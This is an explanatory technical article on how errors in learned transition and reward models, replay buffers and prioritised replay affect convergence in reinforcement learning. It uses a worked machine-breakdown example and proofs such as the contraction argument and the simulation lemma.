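# Learned transition and reward models in reinforcement learning: when model error does and does not affect convergence guarantees

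## Decision processes, value targets and three kinds of model

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from reward which actions to take. After each action, the environment returns a number called the reward and moves to a new situation. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can over many such steps. Most methods estimate values, meaning how much future reward to expect from each situation. An agent can estimate values from its own experience alone. It can also use a model, a function that predicts what an action will lead to, and compute values from the predictions without acting. Using a model saves real experience, which matters when acting causes wear on a robot. But a learned model is nearly always somewhat wrong, and it isn't obvious which of the theory's guarantees still hold.

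### Values and the Bellman equation

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for moving from $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$, expected rewards $R(s,a)$, and a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A reward received $k$ steps later is multiplied by $\gamma^k$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions.

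In a simple example, a machine is either running or broken. While it is running, the operator can run it fast or slowly. Running it fast earns 3 per hour, but with probability 0.25 the machine is broken by the next hour. Running it slowly earns 2.4 per hour and never breaks it. A broken machine earns nothing for an hour and then runs again. The discount factor is 0.8 per hour.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, such as "always fast". Its value function gives the expected discounted sum of rewards from each state onwards:

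$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \mid s, \pi\right].$$

Everything after the first reward is itself a discounted sum that starts one step later, so the value function satisfies the Bellman equation (written here for a policy that picks one action per state):

$$V^\pi(s) = R(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\, V^\pi(s').$$

For "always fast", this gives two equations in two unknowns, $V_{\text{run}} = 3 + 0.8\,(0.75\,V_{\text{run}} + 0.25\,V_{\text{broken}})$ and $V_{\text{broken}} = 0.8\,V_{\text{run}}$. The solution is $V_{\text{run}} = 12.5$ and $V_{\text{broken}} = 10$. The corresponding values for "always slow" are 12 and 9.6, so "always fast" is slightly better, even with breakdowns included.

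### Inside the value target

With larger problems nobody solves these equations directly. Value iteration starts from any table of guesses and replaces each state's value by the best reward-plus-discounted-next-value among the actions:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big].$$

The Bellman operator, here the version that takes a maximum over actions, maps the old table to the new one. For a fixed policy, the maximum drops out. Suppose the current guesses are 10 for running and 8 for broken. Fast gives $3 + 0.8\,(0.75 \cdot 10 + 0.25 \cdot 8) = 10.6$ and slow gives $2.4 + 0.8 \cdot 10 = 10.4$, so the new value for running is 10.6. The value for broken remains $0.8 \cdot 10 = 8$. The update reduces the worst error in the table from 2.5 to 2.0.

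That ratio of 0.8 is the discount $\gamma$. The operator averages next-state values with weights that sum to one, takes a maximum, and multiplies by $\gamma$. Averaging and taking the maximum cannot widen the largest gap between two tables, and multiplying by $\gamma$ shrinks it. The operator is therefore a contraction, meaning that it brings any two inputs closer by a fixed factor below one, so repeating it converges to the same point from every start.

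Value iteration needs the transition probabilities. Temporal-difference learning does without them and uses one transition at a time:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size. Say the operator runs the machine fast, collects 3, and finds it broken. The quantity $r + \gamma V(s')$ is $3 + 0.8 \cdot 8 = 9.4$, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the estimate for the running state moves from 10 to 9.94. Had the machine survived, the quantity would have been 11. Three times out of four it is 11 and once it is 9.4, which averages to 10.6, the number that value iteration computed for the fast action in one go.

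The number towards which an update moves an estimate is the value target, and most of what follows depends on its parts:

$$\text{value target} \;=\; \underbrace{r}_{\text{reward}} \;+\; \gamma\, \underbrace{V}_{\text{current estimate}}\!\big(\underbrace{s'}_{\text{next state}}\big).$$

A model supplies the reward and the next state. An error in the reward adds directly to the target, while an error in the next state makes the update use the value of the wrong state. If a model predicts "running" when the true next state is "broken", the target is too high by $0.8 \cdot (10 - 8) = 1.6$. If the two states had equal values, the mistake would not change the target. The third part of the target, the current value estimate, comes from the learner. Using this estimate in the target is called bootstrapping, and it can introduce error even when the model is perfect.

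An error in one probability can change both the computed value and the preferred action. If a model puts the chance of a breakdown at 0.5 instead of 0.25, the same update gives $3 + 0.8\,(0.5 \cdot 10 + 0.5 \cdot 8) = 10.2$ for fast. This is below the 10.4 for slow, so the preferred action changes from fast to slow.

### Simulators, parametric models and replay buffers

*When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) defines a model as something that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a next state. Three different things fit this definition, or nearly fit it, and all three appear in an early paper, *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1992). Lin trained agents in a 25-by-25 grid world to collect food and avoid four enemies that moved partly at random.

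The program that ran this world was a simulator. An algorithm can start a simulator from any state and try any action, as many times as needed. Lin gave some agents this simulator as a "perfect" model, for comparison. The rules of chess and Go are also perfect models. A simulator of a physical robot is imperfect because it only approximates friction, but an algorithm can still query it from any state.

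Other agents in Lin's experiments had to learn their model. The simplest learned model is a table of counts. The estimated probability of $s'$ after $(s,a)$ is the number of times $s'$ followed, divided by the number of times the agent tried $a$ in $s$, and the estimated reward is the average of the observed rewards (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*). Tables are not feasible when states are images or continuous measurements, so a parametric model is used instead, typically a neural network whose weights minimise the squared difference between predicted and observed next states. Such a network returns a prediction for any state and action, but the prediction alone does not show whether it is accurate. Lin's networks for the enemies' positions were often wrong even after long training, partly because the enemies moved at random and partly because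 the agent's sensors located them only roughly.

A replay buffer is a store of observed transitions. Lin recorded each experience as a quadruple of state, action, next state and reward, and presented the quadruples to the learning algorithm repeatedly. An algorithm cannot use the buffer to try another action in a stored state or find out what else might have happened, but every transition it retrieves really occurred. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that, at the stored state-action pairs, a buffer may be indistinguishable from an accurate deterministic model. If a learned model reproduced every observed transition perfectly, and the agent used it only from observed states, the updates would be the same as replay. They conclude that an imperfect model used in that way should probably not do better than the buffer it learned from. A parametric model therefore has to help in some other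 way, for instance by looking ahead from a current state that the buffer doesn't contain.

Stored transitions and networks also differ in how much memory and computation they need. Each stored transition takes up memory, and the agent loses it completely once it is overwritten. A network has a fixed and comparatively small size, but a single prediction can take a lot of computation when the state is a screen full of pixels.

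### One loop for all of them

Van Hasselt and colleagues put these methods into one generic algorithm. Stripped to its steps, it runs as follows.

1. The agent acts in the environment and observes a reward and a next state.
2. It updates the model with this transition. It may also update its values directly.
3. After some number $M$ of such real steps, planning begins: a sampling procedure $d$ picks a state and an action.
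4. The model returns a reward and a next state for them.
5. The agent updates its values with this modelled transition, and repeats from step 3 until it has done $P$ planning updates. Then it goes back to acting.

"Planning" here means any use of extra computation, without new data, to improve predictions or behaviour. When $P = 0$, the method does not use the model, so it is model-free.

Dyna is the case in which the agent applies the same update rule to real and modelled transitions. If the rule is Q-learning, the result is Dyna-Q. Q-learning keeps a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state and uses $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ as its target. DQN, the deep Q-network that learned Atari games from pixels, is widely seen as the standard model-free method, but it also fits this scheme. It stores each transition as its "model update", retrieves a stored one as its "model query", and then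 takes a Q-learning step on a neural network. This stretches the word "model", as van Hasselt and colleagues admit, but it shows that the real difference between Dyna and DQN is where the transitions come from.

| Algorithm | Model | Do fresh real transitions update the values or policy directly? | Do transitions from the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | none | yes | no |
| Dyna-Q | learned table or network | yes | yes, by the same rule |
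| DQN | replay buffer | no | yes |
| SimPLe | network that predicts Atari screens | no | yes |

SimPLe, a 2019 system by Kaiser and colleagues, relied heavily on planning. It took 102,400 real steps per game, in 16 rounds of 6,400, and drew 15.2 million transitions from its model, about 148 for each real step. The original DQN sampled 32 stored transitions after every 4 real steps, or 8 for each real step.

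The sampling procedure is separate from the model, so an agent can pick states from old experience and then query a model whose dynamics would rarely visit those states. This mismatch is harmless with a table of values as long as every state keeps getting updates, but it can make the values diverge with a function approximator.

Sutton (1990) introduced Dyna in *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming*, following similar proposals by Werbos and by Whitehead and Ballard. Sutton's short summary paper, *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, gives the inner loop in eight lines, starting with the choice between real and hypothetical experience. Sutton compared agents that took 0, 10 and 100 hypothetical steps per real step in a maze of 6 by 9 cells. The agent with 100 had generally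 found the shortest path by its fourth trip, while the agent with none learned only about one more step on each early trip.

Sutton's *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* describes planning with "probabilistic and ofttimes incorrect world models", and the summary paper tests this by changing the maze during the experiment. When a barrier closed the short path, acting on the outdated model kept running two Dyna-Q agents into it, so they found the way round after about 800 steps. When a new shortcut opened, only the agent with a bonus for long-untried actions found it. The plain Dyna-Q agent's model contained no shortcut, so more planning with that model gave the agent no reason to look for one.

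Experience replay appeared by name in a conference paper, Lin (1991), *Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, and Lin developed it in the 1992 article. Basic Q-learning uses each experience once and discards it, although some experiences are rare and others, such as those that damage the agent, are undesirable to repeat. Replay lets the agent reuse them. Lin noted that this is useful only if the laws of the environment do not change, or at least not quickly, because a buffer of outdated transitions can do harm. Lin also criticized Dyna for generating hypothetical situations at random, since it might waste computation on situations that never arise. Lin's own planning agents queried their model only from states they had visited.

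### Three questions and three sources of error

A claim that an algorithm "works with a wrong model" can be about whether its updates converge, what they converge to, or how fast they converge.

In the machine example, value iteration can converge to the wrong values. With the wrong model, whose breakdown chance is 0.5, the weights still sum to one and the discount is still 0.8, so the iteration converges with the same guaranteed rate as in the true model. After 21 sweeps, the distance to the limit is below one per cent of its initial value. But the limit is 12 for running and 9.6 for broken, while the true optimal values are 12.5 and 10, and the resulting policy is "always slow". The run of the iteration doesn't reveal the error, because a smooth approach to a limit looks the same whether the model is right or wrong.

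Learning speed can refer to how much real experience a method needs or how many updates it needs. These measures are easy to confuse, but a method can be fast by one and slow by the other. Sutton's planning agents needed fewer real trips through the maze, but not fewer updates.

The convergence guarantee for tabular methods does not carry over to neural networks. Sutton noted in the summary paper that the existing theory did not directly apply to function approximators, and Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, still lists assuming otherwise as a practical pitfall. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that the values can diverge even without model error, when the transitions come from the true dynamics.

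The simplest reason for a model to be wrong is finite data. If an operator runs the machine fast for four hours, the probability of seeing exactly two breakdowns is 0.21, and the count table then holds the wrong value of 0.5 used above. Count-based estimates approach the true probabilities as samples accumulate. Replay buffers have the same weakness, even though they contain only experiences that really happened. Lin gives the example of an action that brings a heavy penalty 80 per cent of the time. An agent that has just avoided the penalty, and replays that one experience repeatedly, will learn that the action is safe.

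More data does not help when the model class cannot represent the true dynamics. A deterministic model returns a single next state, so if it aims for the most likely outcome, it predicts that the fast machine never breaks. Planning then values the running state at $3/(1-0.8) = 15$ instead of 12.5, however many hours the operator records. Lin's action model was also deterministic. It predicted only the most likely outcome of each action, in a world full of enemies that behaved randomly, and Lin chose it for its simplicity.

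A model can also be queried far from its data. The usual training loss averages prediction error over the states and actions that the data-collecting policy visited, so it can be low even if the model is badly wrong elsewhere. If the operator has only ever run the machine slow, the model's prediction for fast is a default or an extrapolation. The designer can choose the default in a table, but a neural network has none unless someone builds it in. One tabular version in Luo and colleagues gives untried actions equal probabilities for all next states and the lowest possible reward. For the machine that means a 50 per cent chance of breakdown and no earnings, so a planner will never choose fast, and the operator will never collect the data that would correct the entry. By contrast, until R-MAX, an exploration algorithm from 2002, has enough samples of an action, it assumes that the action earns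 the maximum reward and leaves the state unchanged. The planner then chooses fast immediately, and data on the breakdowns over the next few hours correct the model.

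## Tabular planning converges whatever the model's error

In the machine example, value iteration converged at the same guaranteed rate with the wrong breakdown probability as with the right one. The same guarantee holds for any other wrong model if its probabilities are valid, its rewards are bounded and the discount is below one.

To prove this, let $\hat R(s,a)$ and $\hat P(s' \mid s,a)$ be the model's rewards and probabilities, $\hat T$ its Bellman operator, and $V$ and $W$ any two value tables. Two maxima over the same actions differ by at most the largest difference for a single action, and the rewards cancel, so

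$$|\hat T V(s) - \hat T W(s)| \;\le\; \max_a\, \gamma\,\Big|\sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\,[V(s') - W(s')]\Big| \;\le\; \gamma \max_{s'} |V(s') - W(s')|.$$

The last step holds because the probabilities are non-negative and sum to one, which makes the sum a weighted average of gaps. So $\hat T$ is a contraction with factor $\gamma$, and after $k$ sweeps the distance to its limit is at most $\gamma^k$ times the initial distance. The argument doesn't use the true transition probabilities. The limit solves the model's Bellman equation, so it gives the optimal values for the process the model describes, which may differ from the real one.

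Stopping tests don't detect model error either. With $\gamma = 0.8$, if a sweep changes no entry by more than 0.01, the new table is within 0.04 of the limit, which is the model's values, but it could be any distance from the true values.

In asynchronous value iteration, the planner updates one state at a time, in any order, and converges as long as it never permanently stops updating any state. Each update leaves the chosen state's error at most $\gamma$ times the largest error in the table and does not change the other states' values. Once the planner has updated every state, the largest error is therefore at most $\gamma$ times what it was.

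### A model that changes during planning

Dyna agents plan while they are still learning the model, so the operator itself changes between updates. Gullapalli and Barto (1994), in *Convergence of Indirect Adaptive Asynchronous Value Iteration Algorithms*, proved that a planner which always uses the latest estimates still converges to the true optimal values with probability one. Their theorem is for finite, discounted problems with a table of values, and it has three conditions:

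1. The same planner would converge if it had the true model, which in practice means that it keeps updating every state.
2. The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
3. The estimated probabilities and rewards stay bounded and converge to the true ones.

Count-based estimates meet the third condition whenever the agent meets the second. In the proof, each update brings the chosen entry closer to the current model's optimal values by the factor $\gamma$. Those optimal values change with the model, but they depend continuously on its estimates, so they change less as the estimates settle. Eventually they change too little to undo the progress the updates make.

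Gullapalli and Barto state the theorem only for estimates that converge to the correct model, but the same steps apply if the estimates converge to a wrong model. The values then converge to the optimal values of that wrong model.

This can easily happen if the operator knows everything about the machine except the breakdown probability, estimates it by counting, and always takes the action that looks best. Running fast looks better than running slow only while the estimate is below 0.3125. The machine has a one-in-four chance of breaking in its first fast hour. If it does, the estimate becomes 1 and the operator never runs it fast again, so the estimate never changes. Planning then converges to 12 and 9.6, and further planning does not help.

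Acting on the current estimates as if they were true is called certainty equivalence. Gullapalli and Barto point out that learning the model requires continuing to try every action forever, which conflicts with taking the action that currently looks best to earn reward. They leave open how to balance the two.

The agent has to keep trying actions, and the planner has to keep updating states. If the agent stops trying an action, the values still converge, though possibly to the wrong ones. If the planner stops updating a state, that state keeps an outdated value even when the model is perfect, and so may every state that leads to it. In Q-learning without a model, each real transition both provides data and triggers an update, so the two requirements are easy to confuse.

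### Why accuracy at the optimal values is enough

Condition 3 is stronger than it needs to be. Let $V^*$ be the true optimal values and $\hat T_t$ the operator of the model at time $t$, and write $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ for the largest absolute entry of a table. When the planner updates state $s$, the new error satisfies

$$|\hat T_t V_t(s) - V^*(s)| \;\le\; \gamma\,\lVert V_t - V^*\rVert \;+\; |\hat T_t V^*(s) - V^*(s)|.$$

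The first term comes from the contraction. The second is the model's error when the planner applies it to $V^*$. If that error goes to zero, the values converge to $V^*$, regardless of the model's error on other value tables.

Suppose that the machine can break in two ways, a torn belt with probability 0.2 and a burnt motor with probability 0.05, and that either repair takes one hour. A model that permanently swaps these probabilities gives a target for fast that is 0.48 too low when the current guesses for the torn-belt and burnt-motor states are 8 and 4. Both states have a true value of 10, so the error in the target shrinks to zero as the guesses approach 10. Planning with the swapped model therefore converges to the correct value of 12.5.

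*A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model* (Littman and Szepesvári, 1996) turns this idea into a general theorem that also covers updates from single noisy samples. Its update rule $T_t(U,V)$ takes the old table $U$, which it partly keeps, and the table $V$ that it bootstraps from. An actual algorithm uses the same table for both, so $V_{t+1} = T_t(V_t, V_t)$. The paper separates them so that it can consider what happens when the second input is always the correct $V^*$. If repeated updates to the first input then converge to $V^*$, the rule "approximates $T$ at $V^*$", where $T$ is a contraction with fixed point $V^*$.

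For Q-learning the thought experiment is just the averaging of noisy targets whose mean stays fixed, and classical results on stochastic averaging cover that. The theorem says that the real algorithm converges too, with probability one, if there are numbers $G_t(s)$ and $F_t(s)$ between 0 and 1 with the following properties. They appear here as Szita, Takács and Lörincz (2002), in *ε-MDPs*, restate them in an appendix, *The Convergence of a General Value Iteration Process*:

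1. $|T_t(U_1,V^*)(s) - T_t(U_2,V^*)(s)| \le G_t(s)\,|U_1(s) - U_2(s)|$ for all $U_1, U_2$.
2. $|T_t(U,V^*)(s) - T_t(U,V)(s)| \le F_t(s)\,\lVert V^* - V\rVert$ for all $U, V$.
3. From any starting time, the product of the $G_t(s)$ goes to zero, uniformly over the states.
4. For some $\gamma < 1$ and all large enough $t$, $F_t(s) \le \gamma\,(1 - G_t(s))$.

$G$ measures how much of the old entry remains after an update, and $F$ measures how much of the error in the bootstrapped values enters the new one. The third property means that the effect of the initial guesses eventually disappears. The fourth means that whatever replaces the old entry has a smaller error than the worst entry in the table.

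| Update | $G$ where it updates | $F$ where it updates | What property 3 requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full update with the latest model | $0$ | $\gamma$ | it returns to every state for ever |
| Q-learning with step size $\alpha$ | $1-\alpha$ | $\gamma\alpha$ | at every state and action, the step sizes sum to infinity |

For entries that the algorithm does not update, $G = 1$ and $F = 0$. Q-learning also needs step sizes whose squares have a finite sum, so that sampling noise averages out. A full update with a model averages over the model's predicted outcomes, so it needs no step size.

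The theorem holds for any contraction $T$, including the operator of a wrong model. It therefore guarantees that both full updates and Dyna-Q converge to the wrong model's values. *A Unified Analysis of Value-Function-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Szepesvári and Littman, 1999) extended the analysis and again applied it to model-based learning.

For some planning criteria, converging probabilities are not enough. Littman and Szepesvári discuss a risk-averse criterion that counts only the worst next state with non-zero probability. Suppose the operator uses it to plan for the machine and adds a small, shrinking amount to every count, a common way to avoid zeros. The estimates still converge to the true probabilities, but at every finite time the model assigns non-zero probability to a slow machine breaking and to a broken one staying broken, so the worst-case value of running is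 3 instead of 12. Littman and Szepesvári's remedy is to leave a transition's probability at zero until the agent has observed that transition.

If the estimates never settle, the values may not converge, but their error is eventually bounded. *ε-MDPs* shows that if the update rule eventually comes within $\kappa$ of the correct result when applied to $V^*$, the values end up within $2\kappa/(1-\gamma)$ of $V^*$. If the estimated breakdown probability keeps moving between 0.2 and 0.3, $\kappa$ is 0.1 and the values end up within 1 of $V^*$. A Q-learning version of the bound covers sampled transitions whose probabilities keep changing.

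### Replay converges to the values of the batch

Repeated updates from a replay buffer have the same limit as planning with a count table, even though the buffer contains no explicit probabilities. Suppose an operator always runs a machine fast and logs six transitions: running to running twice, running to broken twice, and broken to running twice. The learner applies temporal-difference updates to these six transitions repeatedly, without collecting new data.

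The updates stop moving the estimates, on average, when the errors for each state sum to zero. For the running state this means

$$2\,(3 + 0.8\,V_{\text{run}} - V_{\text{run}}) + 2\,(3 + 0.8\,V_{\text{broken}} - V_{\text{run}}) = 0.$$

Dividing by four gives $V_{\text{run}} = 3 + 0.8\,(0.5\,V_{\text{run}} + 0.5\,V_{\text{broken}})$, which is the Bellman equation of a model with breakdown probability 0.5. The equation for the broken state is $V_{\text{broken}} = 0.8\,V_{\text{run}}$. Solving the two equations gives $V_{\text{run}} \approx 10.71$ and $V_{\text{broken}} \approx 8.57$, while the true values of "always fast" are 12.5 and 10.

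The same algebra works for any batch. If state $s$ occurs $n(s)$ times as a starting point, its summed error is

$$n(s)\,\Big[\hat R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s)\,V(s') - V(s)\Big],$$

where $\hat R$ and $\hat P$ are the averages and frequencies in the batch. It is zero exactly when $V$ solves the Bellman equation of the count table. The limit is therefore the certainty-equivalence solution for the batch, although the learner never computed a probability. Lim and Lee (2023), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning with Experience Replay*, define the same frequencies and average rewards for a replay buffer, and setting their expected error to zero gives these equations.

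How often a state occurs affects only the speed of convergence, because $n(s)$ multiplies the whole bracket. If the learner averages the updates over the six transitions and uses a step size of 0.5, each pass multiplies the largest error by at most 0.967. Value iteration in the equivalent count table multiplies it by at most 0.8. If the learner instead updates on one randomly drawn transition at a time, the estimates converge to 10.71 and 8.57 if the step size shrinks suitably, and otherwise keep fluctuating around those values. More replay of the same six transitions will never bring them to 12.5 and 10.

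### How fast replay learns

In normal use the buffer keeps growing, and its frequencies approach the true probabilities. *Convergence Results For Q-Learning With Experience Replay* (Szlak and Shamir, 2021) shows that tabular Q-learning converges to the true optimal values when it keeps every transition and performs $M$ uniformly drawn replay updates after every $K$ real steps. The difficulty in the proof is that replayed transitions, unlike fresh ones, can have a nonzero average error. This error comes from the difference between the buffer's frequencies and the true probabilities, which only new data reduces. Even heavy replay doesn't cause divergence, as long as real samples keep arriving at a sufficient rate.

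Their rate depends on a constant $c$, defined so that the learner covers all state-action pairs within $|S||A|/c$ iterations, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Replay limits it: $c \le K/(M+K)$. For the ordinary algorithm, which updates one pair at a time, the number of iterations sufficient for an error of $\epsilon$ grows like

$$\left(\frac{3|S||A|}{c}\right)^{\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\log(D_0/\epsilon)} \times \frac{|S||A|}{c\,(1-\gamma)^4\,\epsilon^2},$$

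leaving out logarithmic terms and the reward scale, with $D_0$ a bound on the initial error. The $c$ inside the power dominates. With $\gamma = 0.8$ and $D_0/\epsilon = 10$ the exponent is about 23, so reducing $c$ ninefold multiplies the bound by more than $10^{21}$. Nobody should read that as a forecast. It is an upper bound, for a step size of one over the number of updates, which is known to give worse guarantees than some alternatives. The direction of the effect did show up in experiments, though. In two 20-by-20 grid worlds, more replay meant fewer real steps but more updates in total. With 250,000 replay updates among 750,000 iterations, a schedule that started with little replay and increased it did better than a constant one, as one would expect if early buffers are poor models.

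Szlak and Shamir also constructed a case where replay provably helps. Two nearly deterministic environments are joined by a single link that the agent rarely crosses. With probability at least one half, online Q-learning ends its run with some value still far from correct, because value information from one side has had too few chances to reach the other. Replay after the run can correct the values without new data, again with probability at least one half. The result assumes that replay samples the rare crossing about as often as it occurs in the environment, so the implied model has to be accurate.

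Lim and Lee's analysis covers temporal-difference learning for a fixed policy with a constant step size $\alpha$. The buffer holds only the latest $N$ transitions, and each update averages $L$ random draws from it. Each update multiplies one part of their error bound by $1 - \alpha(1-\gamma)\mu_{\min}$, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the share of time spent in the rarest state. An always-fast machine is broken a fifth of the time, so with $\alpha = 0.5$ the factor is 0.98. The other part does not shrink with more updates. It is of order $L^{-1/4} + N^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes sixteen times as many draws per update and a buffer sixteen times as large. A buffer of fixed size replaces its oldest transition at every step, so the model it implies keeps changing. Without replay, the usual way to reduce the remaining error is a smaller step size, which makes the first part shrink more slowly.

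### Priorities over states and over outcomes

Uniform updating wastes effort on states whose values are already about right. Prioritised sweeping, which Moore and Atkeson introduced in 1993, keeps a queue of states and first updates those where an update seems most useful. In several of their experiments it needed significantly less computation and fewer observations than Q-learning. Every update averages over all the next states in the model, so the order of updates does not affect the limit if the planner keeps updating every state.

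Gullapalli and Barto obtained convergence of prioritised sweeping as a special case of their theorem, but Li and Littman (2008), in *Prioritized Sweeping Converges to the Optimal Value Function*, described their proof as the first formal one, to their knowledge, for prioritised sweeping as a planning algorithm. The general theorem assumes that every state is updated infinitely often, which a priority queue does not obviously ensure. Li and Littman did not address the rate of convergence.

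Prioritised replay chooses among individual transitions, including different outcomes of the same action. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) warns that this changes the solution the estimates converge to, even when the policy and state distribution are fixed. *Actor Prioritized Experience Replay* (2022) traces this change to a shift in the distribution of next states.

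In the machine example, prioritised replay can reverse the ranking of the two policies even when the data are perfectly representative. Suppose the buffer contains four fast hours, one of which ended in a breakdown, and one repair. These frequencies are exactly right, and uniform replay converges to 12.5 and 10. At those values each of the three survivals has an error of $+0.5$ and the breakdown has an error of $-1.5$, so the errors cancel. If the learner instead draws transitions in proportion to the size of their errors, the breakdown gets as many draws as the three survivals together, as if its probability were 0.5, and the estimate falls from 12.5. The errors change as it falls, and it settles at 11.60, the correct value for a machine that breaks down with probability 0.366. "Always slow" is worth 12, which is less than the estimate under uniform replay but more than the estimate under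 prioritised replay.

The remedy is to multiply each update by an importance weight. In the notation of *Prioritized Sequence Experience Replay* (2019), it is

$$w_i = \left(\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{P(i)}\right)^{\beta},$$

where $N$ is the number of stored transitions and $P(i)$ the probability of drawing transition $i$. With $\beta = 1$ the weights cancel the priorities in the average update and the limit is 12.5 again. With $\beta = 0.5$ it is 11.91, still below 12. Schaul and colleagues let $\beta$ rise and reach 1 only at the end of learning, so for most of a run the learner is heading for a somewhat wrong limit.

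Weighting whole state-action pairs does not have this problem in a table, because it rescales all outcomes of an action together. *Experience Replay with Likelihood-free Importance Weights* (2020) makes a corresponding point about large networks, that priorities over pairs seem to matter little to the solution if the targets are unbiased and the network can drive every error to zero.

### Where the proof fails

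Some tasks have no discount because they are certain to end. Suppose each hour of a repair gives a reward of $-1$ and succeeds with probability 0.1, after which the task is over. The update is $V \leftarrow -1 + 0.9\,V$, which converges to $-10$ because the 0.9 probability of continuing acts as a discount factor. But there is a 35 per cent chance that the first ten hours all fail, and a count-based model built from them gives the task no chance of ending. The update becomes $V \leftarrow -1 + V$, and $V$ falls by 1 at every sweep without limit. If the hourly reward were 0, the update would be $V \leftarrow V$, and the planner would return its initial guess. A discount of 0.99 restores convergence, but the limit is $-100$, whereas the true discounted value is $-9.17$. Littman and Szepesvári's theory extends to undiscounted problems in which every policy eventually ends the task, but the learned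 model can lack this property even when the real task has it.

The assumption that the weights are probabilities can also break. A model that predicts a separate number for each next state, without normalising them, can produce weights that sum to more than one. The guaranteed contraction factor is then $\gamma$ times the largest sum. For the slow machine with a weight of 1.1 on "running", the update is $V \leftarrow 2.4 + 0.88\,V$, which converges to 20 instead of 12. With a weight of 1.3, the update is $V \leftarrow 2.4 + 1.04\,V$, and the value grows without limit. The guarantee fails once the largest sum reaches $1/\gamma$, which is 1.25 here and just over 1.01 at a discount of 0.99. Negative weights can break the guarantee even when the total is one, because the bound depends on the sum of absolute values, so weights of 1.5 and $-0.5$ count as 2.

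## How far transition and reward errors move the values

In a model with a breakdown probability of 0.5, "always fast" has a value of 10.71, but its true value is 12.5. The model's error for a single hour and the number of hours the machine is expected to run under the model exactly determine this gap of 1.79.

### An exact formula for the error

Fix a policy, and let $P$ and $r$ be its true transition matrix and rewards, and $\hat P$ and $\hat r$ the model's. The true values satisfy $V = r + \gamma P V$, and the model's values satisfy $\hat V = \hat r + \gamma \hat P \hat V$. Subtracting the first equation from the second, then adding and subtracting $\gamma \hat P V$, gives

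$$\hat V - V = (\hat r - r) + \gamma(\hat P - P)V + \gamma \hat P(\hat V - V).$$

The unknown error $\hat V - V$ appears on both sides. Solving for it, with $I$ for the identity matrix, gives

$$\hat V - V = (I - \gamma \hat P)^{-1}\big[\,(\hat r - r) + \gamma(\hat P - P)V\,\big].$$

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (Agarwal, Kakade and Yang, 2019) and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) both start from this identity but leave out the reward term because they treat the rewards as known.

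The bracket is the one-step error, the amount by which the model's value target would be off if it bootstrapped from the true values. In the running state, the wrong model moves 0.25 of probability from a state worth 12.5 to a state worth 10, so the one-step error is $0.8 \cdot 0.25 \cdot (10 - 12.5) = -0.5$. In the broken state, the model is right and the error is zero.

The inverse matrix adds these errors up over time. It equals $I + \gamma \hat P + \gamma^2 \hat P^2 + \dots$, so its entries are the discounted numbers of visits to each state that the model predicts from each starting state. Starting from a running machine, the model predicts 3.57 discounted hours in the running state, so the error of $-0.5$ in that state adds up to $3.57 \cdot (-0.5) = -1.79$.

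Each row of the inverse matrix is non-negative and sums to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the effective horizon. A one-step error can therefore grow by at most that factor, which is 5 for the machine. The errors keep their signs, so an overestimate in one state can offset an underestimate in another.

Swapping the roles of the two processes gives a second form:

$$\hat V - V = (I - \gamma P)^{-1}\big[\,(\hat r - r) + \gamma(\hat P - P)\hat V\,\big].$$

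Here the one-step errors use the model's values, and the sum runs over the states that the policy visits in the real environment. For the machine, the sum is $4.17 \cdot (-0.43)$, which is again $-1.79$. This form makes it easier to see that the model's errors in a state have no effect on the value at the start if the policy never reaches that state in the real environment.

### The simulation lemma and its tight form

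The identity contains $V$, which is unknown until the problem is solved, so the simulation lemma replaces the exact one-step errors with two worst-case errors. The first, $\epsilon_R$, is the largest reward error in any state. The second, $\epsilon_T$, is the largest value of $\sum_{s'}|\hat P(s' \mid s) - P(s' \mid s)|$ over all states $s$. Half of $\epsilon_T$ is the largest share of probability that the model misplaces in any state. For the machine, that share is 0.25, so $\epsilon_T = 0.5$.

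Suppose the rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that the values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Each row of $\hat P - P$ sums to zero, so subtracting the same constant from every entry of $V$ leaves $(\hat P - P)V$ unchanged. Subtracting the midpoint of the range leaves entries no larger than $1/(2(1-\gamma))$. The one-step error is then at most $\epsilon_R + \gamma\epsilon_T/(2(1-\gamma))$, and multiplying by the effective horizon gives

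$$|\hat V(s) - V(s)| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

for every policy and state. Luo and colleagues credit the lemma to Kearns and Singh (2002), who needed it for exploration: it told them how far the values could be off, given how often the agent had tried each action.

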